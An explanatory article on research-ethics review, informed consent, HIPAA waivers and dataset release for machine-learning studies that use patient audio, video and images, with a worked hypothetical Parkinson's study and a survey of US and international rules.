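# Ethics review, consent and data-release rules for machine-learning research on patient recordings

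## What turns a patient's recording into regulated research data?

Machine-learning software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In medicine, many of those examples are patient recordings, meaning audio, video, images, transcripts and physiological signals (such as a heart trace or wrist motion-sensor data) captured from people in care or in a health study. With enough recordings, a model can learn to spot a tumour on a mammogram or a change in how someone walks. The recordings often show a face, contain a voice or are stored with a name and a diagnosis, so research ethics rules and privacy law can both apply to them, though not always together.

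A recording rarely starts out as research data. When a neurologist films a patient's walk to compare it with last year's, the film is part of the patient's care and goes into the medical record. It becomes regulated research data when somebody uses it for research while the patient remains identifiable. According to *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) report on ethics oversight, the ethics board at WHO headquarters counts as research any systematic collection or analysis of data that aims at new knowledge. A project comes under the board's oversight if investigators observe or interact with people, or if people "become individually identifiable" through the investigators' use of medical or other records. The clause about records matters most for machine learning, because a researcher can train a model on thousands of films without meeting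 anyone in them.

### Identifiable data and secondary use

Data are identifiable when someone knows, or can work out, whose they are. The legal test differs by country, and so do the terms for data with a weaker link to the person. De-identified data have had identifiers removed to a stated standard, though some risk of identification may remain. Pseudonymised data have names replaced with codes that someone can still reverse. Data are anonymised only when nobody likely to try could reasonably link them to a person any more. Documents use these terms differently. For example, WHO applies "de-identified" to data that a key can restore, which are pseudonymised in the terms used here. Re-identification means linking de-identified data back to the person they came from. WHO lists voice samples among the data that cannot be de-identified.

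Secondary use is research on data collected for another purpose, such as care or an earlier study. Much medical machine learning is secondary use. WHO gives the example of a team that trains a model on existing mammograms, then tests it on a separate existing set that already has physicians' diagnoses. Because the patients do nothing in such a study, it is hard to say who should have asked for their consent, and when.

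### From the camera to the released model

A study can touch a recording at six steps, and the people who handle it change along the way.

*Longitudinal and Multimodal Recording System to Capture Real-World Patient-Clinician Conversations* (Al Zahidy, Guevara Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to build a dataset for later AI research. A 360-degree tabletop camera films endocrinology appointments with two-channel sound. The patient then fills in a survey about the visit, and staff copy diagnoses, medications, clinical notes and portal messages from the health record. A participant code links these data. Patients and clinicians consent on a tablet, and any adult guest must agree aloud. If a guest declines or a child is present, the visit is not recorded.

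By August 2025, 212 of the 281 eligible patients approached by staff had consented, as had 35 of 36 clinicians. A quarter of patients declined to be recorded, which weakens the claim that patients would surely have agreed if asked. That figure comes from one clinic, which excluded people with cognitive impairment and people who needed an interpreter, so it may not apply to other patients. The project also shows how linking a video of a conversation to the patient's medication list reveals more than the video alone. Al Zahidy and colleagues call their final analysis dataset deidentified, but if the clinic can still match the codes to patients, the dataset would probably count as pseudonymised under European law.

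Next, someone must label each example for the software. For a film of a patient, that can mean a neurologist scoring the gait or a typist transcribing the speech. Research teams often send such work to crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, so people outside the clinic may see the material. WHO notes that it is also unclear whether the crowd workers are themselves research participants.

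During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The result is a file of those numbers rather than a copy of the recordings, although it can retain traces of individual examples.

Publication makes small parts of the material public, such as a still frame in a journal article, a quotation from a transcript, or a clip in a conference talk.

Releasing the dataset exposes much more, and it is hard to undo. WHO describes a case from New Zealand in which a clinical researcher obtained chest X-rays from a public health service with the approval of a university's ethics board. The researcher de-identified the images and offered them to researchers worldwide under a data agreement. A later project found that software could link individual chest X-rays to one another, so anyone with named X-rays of the same patients could identify the patients in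 the released ones. A request then went out to remove the data from the hosting platforms and stop the sharing, but such a request may not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

The last step is releasing the model, either as a file for others to use or inside a product. WHO notes that published AI research can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months, compared with about a decade for many drugs. That leaves little time to notice a mistake in how the team obtained the recordings.

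### Four questions that people run together

Permission to use a recording involves four separate questions, each settled by a different instrument, although researchers often treat it as a single question.

| Question | Who answers it | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Must a board review the study? | The ethics board or the institution's research office, applying national research rules | The research regulation (in the US, the Common Rule) and a written approval or exemption |
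| Must the person consent? | The person, unless an ethics board lifts the requirement | A consent form, or a waiver of consent |
| May the holder disclose the recording? | The hospital or other holder, under privacy law | A release form, or another ground that the law allows |
| What may the recipient do with it? | The holder and the recipient, by contract | A data use agreement |

An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in many other countries. The Common Rule is the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. Other countries have their own laws, such as Switzerland's Human Research Act.

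Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after hearing its purpose, procedures and risks, and the choices they have. It can cover one named study, or it can be broad consent, which covers a described range of future research. A waiver of consent is an ethics board's decision to let a study go ahead without asking the people concerned. Boards usually grant one only when the study carries minimal risk, meaning no more than the risk of daily life or routine examinations.

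Privacy law governs disclosure. A participant signs a release form to let recordings be shared beyond the people who made them. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law that binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, the formal version is called an authorization. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs disclosure, and consent is only one of the grounds a hospital may rely on. A data use agreement is a contract in which the recipient accepts limits on using the data, passing them on or trying to identify anyone.

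Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A participant's consent to being filmed by a hospital places no duty on a laboratory abroad that later receives the film; the agreement between the hospital and the laboratory does. If a board waives consent, the research can proceed, but the hospital still needs a lawful ground for sharing the recordings. Privacy law can also apply to research that is exempt from review. The Common Rule does not cover research on de-identified health records, so an American team may not need a board, but the GDPR generally still covers pseudonymised recordings.

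Britain's National Health Service transferred identifiable patient records to the AI company DeepMind without explicit consent from the patients or approval from an ethics board. Both organisations argued that consent was implied. WHO suggests that they may have been willing to avoid review while the rules for AI research were still unsettled. Even if the patients had given implied consent, it would bear on whether the records could be transferred, but it could not settle whether the project was research that an ethics board should have reviewed.

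### Where the principles come from

Most of the thinking behind these instruments predates modern machine learning. In the United States the usual starting point is the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The commission tied each of its three principles to a practice: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to weighing risks against benefits, and justice to the fair selection of participants. US regulators later based the Common Rule on these principles.

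The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the *Declaration of Helsinki* in 1964 and last amended it in October 2024. Under the 2024 version, researchers must obtain an ethics board's approval before they begin, and the board may suspend a study that is already running. The declaration also calls for researchers to obtain consent for the collection, processing, storage and "foreseeable secondary use" of identifiable or re-identifiable data. Where consent is "impossible or impracticable to obtain", secondary research on stored data may go ahead only after a board has considered and approved it.

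The words "foreseeable" and "impracticable" in that passage leave a lot open. A clinician who filmed patients fifteen years ago could hardly have foreseen the training of a video model, and the WMA does not define "impracticable". WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki* mentions eight meetings from the revision work, including one in Tel Aviv on big data, machine learning and AI. WHO nonetheless finds that the 2024 text does not yet fully address research through digital tools.

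For large collections the WMA has a companion text, the Declaration of Taipei, which dates from 2002 and which the WMA (2016) revised to cover health databases and biobanks (stores of biological samples with their associated data). It applies to any use of identifiable data beyond the individual's own care, research or not. The WMA's reason, on its *Declaration of Taipei* page, is that the major risks may come from commercial, administrative or political uses of health data more than from science. The declaration demands a good deal of anyone who collects data for "multiple and indefinite uses". Consent is valid only if the person has learned, among other things:

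- the purpose of the database and the rules of access to it
- the risks, and how the database protects privacy
- any commercial use, and any transfer to other institutions or countries
- that once the data become non-identifiable, the person may not be able to find out what happens to them and can no longer withdraw consent.

An independent ethics board must approve the database and check whether the original consent is sufficient for each planned use. People may withdraw identifiable data at any time, but only from future use, and this rule is hard to apply to a model that has already finished training.

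The WMA began revising the Taipei text in April 2025. *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) attributes the revision to advances in AI, genomics and cross-border data sharing. The main dispute is about consent. The programme of the WMA's *Fourth Open Expert Meeting* (2026), held in Oslo in September, includes the question of whether safeguards other than consent can justify the extensive research use of health registries in the Nordic countries. The WMA has listed a *Fifth Open Expert Meeting*, and the 2016 wording stands for now.

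The most practical of the international texts is the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016) from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO founded in 1949. It replaced a version about "biomedical" research, a term that the CIOMS working group thought too narrow to cover research with health data. Under Guideline 12, which covers stored data, researchers who collect data for research need either specific or broad consent. If the data were gathered earlier without consent to future research, a board may waive consent when the study would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk to the participants or their group. Under Guideline 22, researchers who use online data should tell people what they intend to do with the data,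 how they will protect the data and what privacy risks remain, and should leave out the data of anyone who refuses.

These texts are norms, and a hospital does not break the law merely by ignoring one. Legislatures and regulators turn them into legal duties. WHO reports that most countries have enacted laws or regulations based on the international ethics standards, but that most governments have not yet revised their national guidelines to reflect AI research. India is an exception, as its medical research council issued guidelines on AI in 2023. The WMA insists that no national rule should weaken the protections in the Helsinki text, and it asks journals to reject research that departs from them, which gives the declaration some force even where no law applies. The Taipei text, by contrast, accepts other procedures in place of its own if a national law authorises them under strict data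 protection rules, provided that the law was democratically adopted and respects human rights.

### An invented study

One invented example runs through what follows. A hospital wants to train a model that recognises signs of Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disorder that affects movement and often speech. Its researchers film 200 people with the disease walking and speaking. They add 5,000 old recordings that doctors in the hospital's clinics made during care, and 1,000 YouTube videos in which people say they have Parkinson's. The team wants to publish the dataset and the trained model.

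WHO sorts data for AI research into newly collected data, previously collected data and social media data, and this study has some of each. It raises at least these questions:

- Does one ethics board review the whole project, or could some of the material escape review altogether?
- What must the 200 volunteers hear about a public dataset, and about companies that might build on the model? Who decides for a volunteer whose disease has affected their capacity to consent?
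- If a volunteer withdraws after training has finished, what does the hospital have to remove?
- Must the hospital trace the patients in the 5,000 clinic recordings, some of whom will have moved or died? If a board waives consent, may the clinic then pass the films to an outside laboratory?
- Does posting a video on YouTube amount to agreeing to research? What if a daughter uploaded the film of her father?
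- Can anyone anonymise a film of a face and a voice and still leave the gait and speech that the model needs?
- What should people who download the dataset have to sign, and who would find out if they broke the terms?
- Which country's rules apply if a partner university abroad does the labelling?
- Is the trained model itself data about the people in the recordings?
- What changes if the hospital later sells the model as a diagnostic product?

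## When must an ethics board review a machine-learning study, and what does it check?

In the United States, the Common Rule determines whether the hospital's Parkinson's study needs ethics board review. Under the rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a research office asks in order whether the activity is research, whether the rule binds the institution, whether the study involves a human subject, and whether an exemption applies. The process can end at different questions for the study's 200 volunteers, 5,000 clinic recordings and 1,000 YouTube videos.

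### Does the Common Rule apply?

Research means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes journalism, oral history, official public health surveillance, and some criminal justice and national security work. Developers can argue that it also excludes collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), considered that argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepts the argument only if nobody will use the algorithm beyond the original dataset. If developers want a tool for other patients, SACHRP compares the work to developing a laboratory diagnostic test and wants the same degree of oversight. The Parkinson's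 team plans to publish its model, so its work is research.

The rule covers research conducted, funded or otherwise regulated by a federal department that has adopted it. If a federal grant funds the hospital's study, the rule applies even if some of the filming takes place abroad. The rule generally doesn't cover a start-up that buys recordings and trains a model with investors' money, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for clinical studies of medical products.

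Joint projects are harder to classify because the regulation places duties on institutions "engaged" in the research but doesn't define "engaged." Molly Klote directed the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the rule, until the government dismissed her in July 2025. She said in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) that the field still lacks clear guidance on engagement. OHRP's guidance on the subject dates from 2008. A university that only labels the hospital's films could reasonably be unsure whether it needs ethics board review.

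A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator either obtains information through contact, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. The 200 volunteers qualify because the team meets and films them. The clinic patients qualify only if their films are private and identifiable. The films are private because patients can reasonably expect that information they give for their care won't be published. The films are identifiable if the investigator knows or could readily find out who the patients are.

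The rule does not cover research on private information that does not meet that test, such as a genome sequence without a name or address (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If a clinic removes patients' identities before sharing its data, the researchers may have no human subjects and so need no exemption. A film that still shows a face may be covered, because face-recognition software may be able to identify the patient. The rule also excludes films of patients who have died, because a human subject must be alive, but HIPAA protects their records for 50 years after death.

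SACHRP also considered whether a face in a huge training set is information "about" the person if nobody wants to learn anything about that individual. The committee did not think the drafters had intended the answer to depend on what researchers want to learn, and it warned that adding such a test would needlessly complicate decisions. It was more concerned about the word "identifiable". Since 2018 the rule has required federal agencies to re-examine what the word means within a year and then at least every four years, with help from experts in re-identification. In October 2022 SACHRP called that re-examination overdue.

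### Exemption 4 and the recordings that already exist

Research on human subjects can still be exempt. Eight categories qualify, and most secondary use of recordings goes through exemption 4. A study needs to fit only one of its four branches:

- **Public sources.** The identifiable information is publicly available.
- **Notes without identities.** The investigator records the information so that nobody can readily work out whose it is, directly or through a linked code, and neither contacts nor re-identifies the people.
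- **HIPAA-regulated use.** The research consists only of collecting and analysing identifiable health information, and HIPAA already regulates the investigator's use of it as research, health care operations or public health activity.
- **Government data.** A federal agency, or someone acting for it, uses information that the government collected for purposes other than research, and stores any identifiable results under specified federal privacy laws.

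For hospital recordings the HIPAA branch matters most, because it doesn't require removing identities. The hospital's own researchers could analyse all 5,000 films, with faces and names, without meeting the Common Rule's approval criteria or consent requirements. They would still need each patient's authorization under HIPAA or a waiver of it, so someone would review privacy. The branch applies only while HIPAA regulates the use. If the films go to a technology company not bound by HIPAA, the company's researchers need another basis.

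Exemption 4's branch for notes without identities is a poor fit for video. Copying patient films onto a training server probably does not qualify, because each copy still shows the patient. A researcher who watches the films and writes down walking speeds, with no code linking them to patients, probably does qualify. The exemption also extends to children's records, so the same rules would apply to a paediatric clinic's films. The branch for public sources could cover the YouTube videos, although posting a film about one's illness is weak evidence that one agrees to research.

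SACHRP thinks the branches for public sources and for notes without identities can cover much machine-learning research, and it considers this a problem. The exemptions predate the widespread use of large-scale data analysis. The committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in the data. Patients must give information to get care, and removing their names protects them less each year as more datasets become available to match against. In an earlier version of the advice, which it approved in July 2022 and HHS then posted, the committee called the use of exemption 4 "particularly problematic" for social media posts and de-identified medical records.

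The study of the 200 new volunteers might also avoid full review under Exemption 3, which covers brief, harmless behavioural tasks with adults who agree in advance and allows audiovisual recording. Walking and talking for a camera might fit. Because the recordings would identify people, and disclosure of a Parkinson's diagnosis could damage their job prospects, the exemption would require a limited review, in which the board checks only the protection of privacy and confidentiality. Using a wrist sensor would probably rule out the exemption, which covers verbal or written responses and audiovisual recording but does not mention body signals.

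The regulation does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. Klote told Defino that such decisions could rest on a checklist, or on someone reading a protocol and thinking it looked exempt. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, she had built an online tool that asks researchers branching questions and sends each project to the right office. She was adapting it for HHS-funded studies when she lost her post, and the work stopped.

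### Expedited or full review

A study that the rule covers and does not exempt goes to the board for full or expedited review. In a full review, a majority of members must attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. In an expedited review, the chair or one or more experienced members decide on the board's behalf. They can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it.

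Expedited review is open to minor changes in approved studies and to research on a list that HHS published in 1998, as long as the risk is minimal. Two categories on the list fit patient recordings. Category 6 covers data from voice, video, digital or image recordings made for research, which includes the recordings of the 200 volunteers. Category 5 covers material collected for other purposes, such as treatment, which includes the clinic films if no exemption applies. Studies reviewed this way generally don't need the yearly review that full-board studies do, unless the board decides otherwise.

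A study on the list can still carry more than minimal risk. A reviewer who finds that it does can send it to the full board, and must record why. SACHRP expects data-only AI research to count as minimal risk, because the standard compares a study's risks with those of everyday life, where data collection and use are now ubiquitous. A problem with this reasoning is that research appears less risky as companies gather more data about people. For the Parkinson's study, it is better to ask what would happen to a participant if an employer or insurer saw the film, which is much more likely with a public dataset than with a locked server.

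When several US institutions take part in a study, they must normally rely on one board for the American part of the work. Klote told Defino that relying on one board was good in theory but "incredibly difficult" at the VA. Some university partners could not act as the reviewing board because their computer systems did not meet federal security rules, and the VA had to grant repeated waivers. A partner university abroad would still have to follow its own country's rules.

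### What the board has to find

To approve a study, the board must find that it meets all the criteria in section 46.111 of the regulation:

- The design minimises risk, where appropriate by using procedures that patients already undergo for their care.
- The risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is equitable.
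- Researchers will seek informed consent, and will document it, unless the board waives either requirement.
- Where appropriate, the plan includes monitoring the data for participants' safety.
- Where appropriate, the plan protects participants' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

The study also needs extra safeguards if some participants are vulnerable to pressure, for example because a disease has impaired their ability to make decisions. Research on existing recordings meets most of these requirements easily because participants undergo nothing new, so the board mainly checks privacy and consent.

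Under the regulation's criterion on risks and benefits, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it assesses risk. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Suppose the Parkinson's model works well on video calls, and an employer later uses it to screen job applicants for early signs of the disease. Or suppose it misses the disease more often in women because most of the old clinic films show men. Under the usual reading, neither possibility counts against approval, because the harm comes from using the finding and may fall on people who were never in the study.

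Under the instruction, a board can still consider some concerns about a trained model. If the model file could reveal that a particular patient was in the training data, the board can weigh that risk, because the harm would fall on a participant and come from the research itself. A reasonable defence of the limit is that, without it, a board could block a study because its members disliked what policymakers might do with the result, and few boards have the knowledge to predict that.

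SACHRP objected that the limit works in one direction. The importance of the knowledge, including its value to people outside the study, counts in favour of approval, but the harm that the same knowledge might do to other people does not count against it. The committee argued that AI research benefits from this mismatch because its most important harms fall on groups. It cited genomic research at Arizona State University, which used samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, as a sign that harm to a group can matter in biomedical work. The committee asked for federal guidance because leaving each hospital to solve the problem alone would give some communities better protection than others.

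### Two waivers with different conditions

If the hospital wants to use the clinic films without contacting the patients, it may need two waivers, one of consent under the Common Rule and one of authorization under HIPAA. An ethics board can grant both. Under HIPAA, a privacy board, which is a smaller body that looks only at privacy, can also grant the authorization waiver.

| Condition | Waiver of consent (Common Rule) | Waiver of authorization (HIPAA) |
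|---|---|---|
| Risk | No more than minimal risk to participants | No more than minimal risk to privacy, shown by a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity unless there is a good reason to keep them, and written assurances against improper reuse or disclosure |
| Need for the waiver | The research could not practicably go ahead without it | The same |
| Need for identities | The research could not practicably use the information in a non-identifiable form | The research could not practicably go ahead without the protected health information |
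| Rights and welfare | The waiver will not adversely affect them | No separate condition |
| Informing people later | Whenever appropriate, participants receive further relevant information | No such condition |

The conditions overlap enough that boards often decide both waivers at the same meeting, but the HIPAA assurances limit what a team can do later. A hospital that has promised in writing not to pass the films on, except in the few situations HIPAA allows, cannot then post them for download. A waiver might let the hospital train its model on the 5,000 clinic films, but to publish the films themselves, it would have to de-identify them first or obtain the patients' authorization.

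The Common Rule also bars ethics boards from waiving consent for anyone who refused broad consent to the storage and research use of their identifiable data. A hospital that offers broad consent therefore has to track every refusal for as long as it holds the data, which gives it a reason not to offer broad consent.

### Is asking 5,000 patients "not practicable"?

Neither set of rules defines "practicably", but the word applies to carrying out the research. A team therefore has to explain why the study could not reasonably go ahead if it asked patients for permission, and showing that asking would be tedious is not enough.

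Suppose that of the 5,000 people in the clinic films, 600 have died, 900 have moved without leaving an address, and the hospital can reach the other 3,500. At 20 minutes each for a letter and a phone call, contacting them takes about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks of work for one person, which a funded project can manage. If 60 per cent agree, the team has 2,100 films. To claim that getting consent from the reachable patients is impracticable, the team then needs a reason besides the workload, such as evidence that 2,100 films are too few or that the people who agree differ from those who don't.

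The case for waiving consent is strong for the 900 patients the hospital cannot find. The 600 who have died are not human subjects under the Common Rule, and HIPAA has a separate provision for research on their records. A board need not give one answer for the whole archive. It could require consent from patients who still attend the clinic and waive it for the rest, or waive it for everyone if the hospital posts notices and removes the recordings of anyone who objects.

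To meet the condition about identities, the team must show that it needs identifiable recordings. It cannot show this if its model studies only walking and would learn just as well from films with blurred faces, as such a model may. But Parkinson's disease also reduces facial movement, and a model meant to detect that needs to see the face. Relying more on the face makes this condition easier to meet, but it also makes it harder to argue that the privacy risk is minimal.

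In practice, boards seem likely to accept less justification than this. SACHRP predicted that AI research reaching a board would "very likely" qualify for a waiver, because researchers could not practicably do the work without one. It gave no count of actual decisions.

### Does asking for consent distort the data?

The main argument for waivers is the scientific one that if the people who agree differ from those who refuse or cannot be asked, the dataset no longer represents the patients the model will serve. The best-known case is a Canadian stroke registry. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) reported that nurses enrolled 39 per cent of eligible patients in the first phase and 51 per cent in the second. In the second phase, 6.9 per cent of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 21.9 per cent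 of those not enrolled. A model trained only on the consenting patients would have learned from much milder strokes than average.

Many of the missing patients had died or gone home before a nurse could speak to them. They were missing largely because of when consent was requested, so their absence is weak evidence of how many people object. A board can address the gap by waiving consent for patients whom nobody could ask, while still respecting everyone else's answers.

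*Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) pooled 17 studies with about 160,000 eligible patients, two-thirds of whom had consented. Participants differed from non-participants, but the direction and size of the differences varied from study to study. Researchers therefore cannot assume that asking for consent will ruin a dataset, nor can they correct for its effect in advance.

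Some patients refuse when asked, as a quarter did at the Mayo Clinic. Leaving them out may weaken a model, but including them under a waiver of consent means using the recordings of people who would have said no. That is easier to defend for a database of blood pressures than for a film of someone struggling to speak. A waiver also does not add people who never reached the clinic. If the neurology department mostly sees wealthier patients who live nearby, the 5,000 films will overrepresent those patients, with or without consent.

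### What boards now ask about AI

Boards apply the same criteria to AI research as to any other research. The regulation requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution, but none of them has to understand machine learning. The board may invite outside experts, but they cannot vote. Several institutions have therefore added their own questions. The VA has piloted supplemental AI questions for its boards, and two universities have published detailed accounts of how they handle AI studies.

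The University of Washington introduced its procedure on 29 August 2025, for studies that medical school researchers lead and that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. Researchers fill in an AI supplement, and the board reviews one stage of development at a time:

- In discovery, the team explores algorithms on existing or sometimes newly gathered data.
- In translation, it tests and validates the system.
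- In deployment, it uses the system in a study that may affect patients' care.

Studies in the discovery and translation stages must not influence anyone's treatment and usually receive expedited review. Deployment studies are more likely to go to the full board. Each new stage needs a fresh application or an amendment, so approval to train a model does not cover using it on patients.

The university made a bigger change to its interpretation of who counts as a human subject. Some AI research on de-identified data that previously needed no review now needs it, because of the risk of re-identification. This addresses SACHRP's complaint about "identifiable" at the local level. The university also checks for biased training data under the criterion on equitable selection of participants, so a board can ask whose recordings went into a model even if it cannot weigh the long-range effects of the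 model's bias. The university still accepts that studies using only existing data may qualify for a waiver of consent.

Emory University in Atlanta draws the line more narrowly, at least as Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, describes it. Chuan Huang, a radiology researcher who reviews AI studies for the university's board, gave the talk in August 2026 and stressed that it was not official policy. Emory's form separates conventional machine learning from advanced AI, which gets AI-specific screening. The screening questions cover:

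- whether the model keeps learning during the study
- whether training uses identifiable health information
- whether the team will keep or share the trained model, and what moves between institutions
- who sees the outputs, and whether they affect anyone's eligibility, safety or care.

An AI expert joins the review when a study raises serious concerns of this kind, but the board still makes the decision. Huang asks whether an AI problem affects participants and could change what the board requires. He treats errors in a model that only analyses old scans as mainly a scientific matter, but a chatbot that gives patients unscripted advice about cancer as a safety matter for the board.

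Under Huang's approach, the Parkinson's study would probably need expert review when the model was released, because he lists releasing a model trained on identifiable information as a usual trigger if the model may disclose something about participants. At Washington, the same study would begin as discovery, probably with an expedited review, and return to the board if the hospital wanted to try the model on patients. Both approaches require researchers to state where the recordings go and what happens to the model afterwards. Neither document reports how many studies the new questions changed or stopped, so their effect on participants is still unknown.

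### The plan to widen the exemptions

Some universities are bringing more AI research before their boards, while the federal government is considering changes that could reduce the amount of research boards review. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS announced that it was considering revisions to the Common Rule, such as clearer terminology, wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" and more flexibility in reviewing trivial changes to a study's protocol. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the plan as RIN 0937-AA16, "Human Research Protections: Exemptions and Clarifying Provisions Related to Institutional Review Board Oversight".

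The plan is at the proposed-rule stage, meaning HHS intends to publish draft text for public comment. The policy tracker in *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, from the professional body PRIM&R, lists it as an upcoming proposed rule and dates the entry to 1 July 2026. Avi Blizovsky (2026), reporting in Hebrew for the science news site Hayadan, found no wording for the new exemptions in early October. Critics writing at the end of that month still cited only the agenda entry. Nobody outside government could yet tell whether the low-risk activities would include research on recordings.

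HHS argues that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research", according to an agenda entry quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026). The department wants to shift protective effort towards high-risk studies and to have rules that suit hospitals where research takes place alongside routine improvement of care. *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (National Academies, 2025) made a broader case for simplification and set out options that its committee expected to make research more productive.

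Klote supports part of this. She told Defino that she had wanted to deregulate and streamline, and she favoured a new exemption for studies of how hospitals adopt proven treatments. But she also wanted evidence first. When the agencies last overhauled the rules, they promised better protection with less "burden, delay, and ambiguity" (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017), but Klote said that nobody had collected data on whether some of the main changes worked, including the single-board requirement. She also doubted that limited review worked, but would not change it without a study. The VA had agreed to fund a coordinator for such experiments, but after her dismissal she doubted that OHRP had the staff to pursue them.

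Blizovsky's objections start from a concession in the agenda entry itself that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the new rules differently. Blizovsky asks why the flexibility boards already have is not enough, and who would decide that a study was low-risk, since a researcher in a hurry has a reason to call it that. Gill, a political commentator who opposes the administration, objects most to a planned clarification of "undue influence", meaning improper pressure to take part in research, and fears weaker protection for vulnerable people. In *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, written for an activist group, butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026) extend the worry to prisoners, detained immigrants and nursing-home residents.

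Those fears go beyond the published plan, which concerns subpart A of the regulations. Prisoners and children have their own subparts. But the provision that keeps most prisoner research from being exempt is in subpart A, so HHS could change it in the same rulemaking.

Wider exemptions would probably change little for old clinic films, many of which can already qualify for exemption 4, but they could have a larger effect on new recordings. If HHS exempted low-risk filming outright, a board might never check how the hospital stored the 200 volunteers' films or whether it should publish them. Requiring a limited privacy review as a condition of the new exemption would keep that check in place.

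## What must patients be told, and can they withdraw after a model is trained?

Unless the ethics board waives consent, the Parkinson's team must explain the study to each of the 200 volunteers before filming. Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists nine basic elements that researchers must cover and nine more to add where appropriate. The explanation must begin with a short summary of the points most likely to affect someone's decision, in language the volunteer understands. Researchers may not ask volunteers to give up legal rights or to release the hospital from liability for negligence. If the disease has impaired a volunteer's capacity to consent, a legally authorised representative decides instead.

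| Basic element | Importance for recordings |
|---|---|
| Purpose, duration and procedures | High: training a model is a purpose, and so is building a dataset for others |
| Foreseeable risks | High: someone may recognise the participant |
| Expected benefits | Moderate: participants rarely gain anything themselves |
| Alternative treatments | Low: filming seldom replaces treatment |
| How far records will stay confidential | High: a face or voice identifies its owner |
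| Compensation and care after injury, if the risk is more than minimal | Low |
| Whom to contact | Moderate: people need it years later if they want to withdraw |
| Participation is voluntary, and people may stop without penalty | High: stopping is harder to define once copies and models exist |
| Whether researchers may reuse the data after removing identifiers | High: few films are easy to de-identify |

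The confidentiality element requires researchers to describe "the extent, if any" to which they will keep records confidential, but doesn't require them to keep anything confidential. A team that plans to publish films of faces can comply by telling volunteers so, but it can't promise to protect their identities and then post the films.

The team must tell patients either that researchers might remove identifiers and then use or share the data in future without asking again, or that they will not reuse the data even after removing identifiers. Neither statement has to mention AI. The first is a poor fit for video because deleting a name from a file leaves the patient's face in it.

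The additional elements include a statement about commercial profit, but only for biospecimens such as blood or tissue. A hospital that might profit from volunteers' blood samples should tell them so, where appropriate, and say whether they will share in the profit. There is no equivalent element for a hospital that sells a model trained on volunteers' films. A board can still require this information, because researchers must tell people whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. The consequences of withdrawing are also an additional element, so a consent form can lawfully omit them if the board thinks they are unimportant.

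### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Under specific consent, volunteers know what they are agreeing to, but the team has to contact them again for each new project. Broad consent lets the team ask once, but volunteers know less about how their recordings will be used.

With tiered consent, participants accept or refuse each use of their recordings separately. A Parkinson's volunteer might let the hospital train its own model and share the video with approved researchers, but refuse publication and use by companies. These four yes-or-no choices give 16 combinations, and the hospital has to store each person's answers with the video and check them before every use. If few people agree to publication, the public dataset will be much smaller than the hospital's own.

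Under dynamic consent, researchers ask participants for consent again as new projects or stages begin, often through an app or website. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, recommends it where researchers see participants regularly over a long period. The draft also warns that consent tools can leave some groups over- or underrepresented. This is a concern in Parkinson's disease, where some patients will have trouble using a touchscreen and others will lose the capacity to decide before the next request arrives. The team could ask each volunteer at the start who should answer for them if they later cannot.

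The hospital could combine these approaches by asking for specific consent for its own model, offering a menu of choices for sharing, and asking again if a company later wants the films for something else.

### Why American institutions seldom use the official broad consent

Many American hospitals ask patients for general permission to use their data in research, but the Common Rule's version, called broad consent, is narrower. Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, describe it as a third option alongside study-specific consent and a waiver, available only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information or biospecimens. The hospital couldn't rely on broad consent to film its 200 volunteers. It could ask the patients in the 5,000 clinic films for broad consent, or add it to the volunteers' forms to cover later studies.

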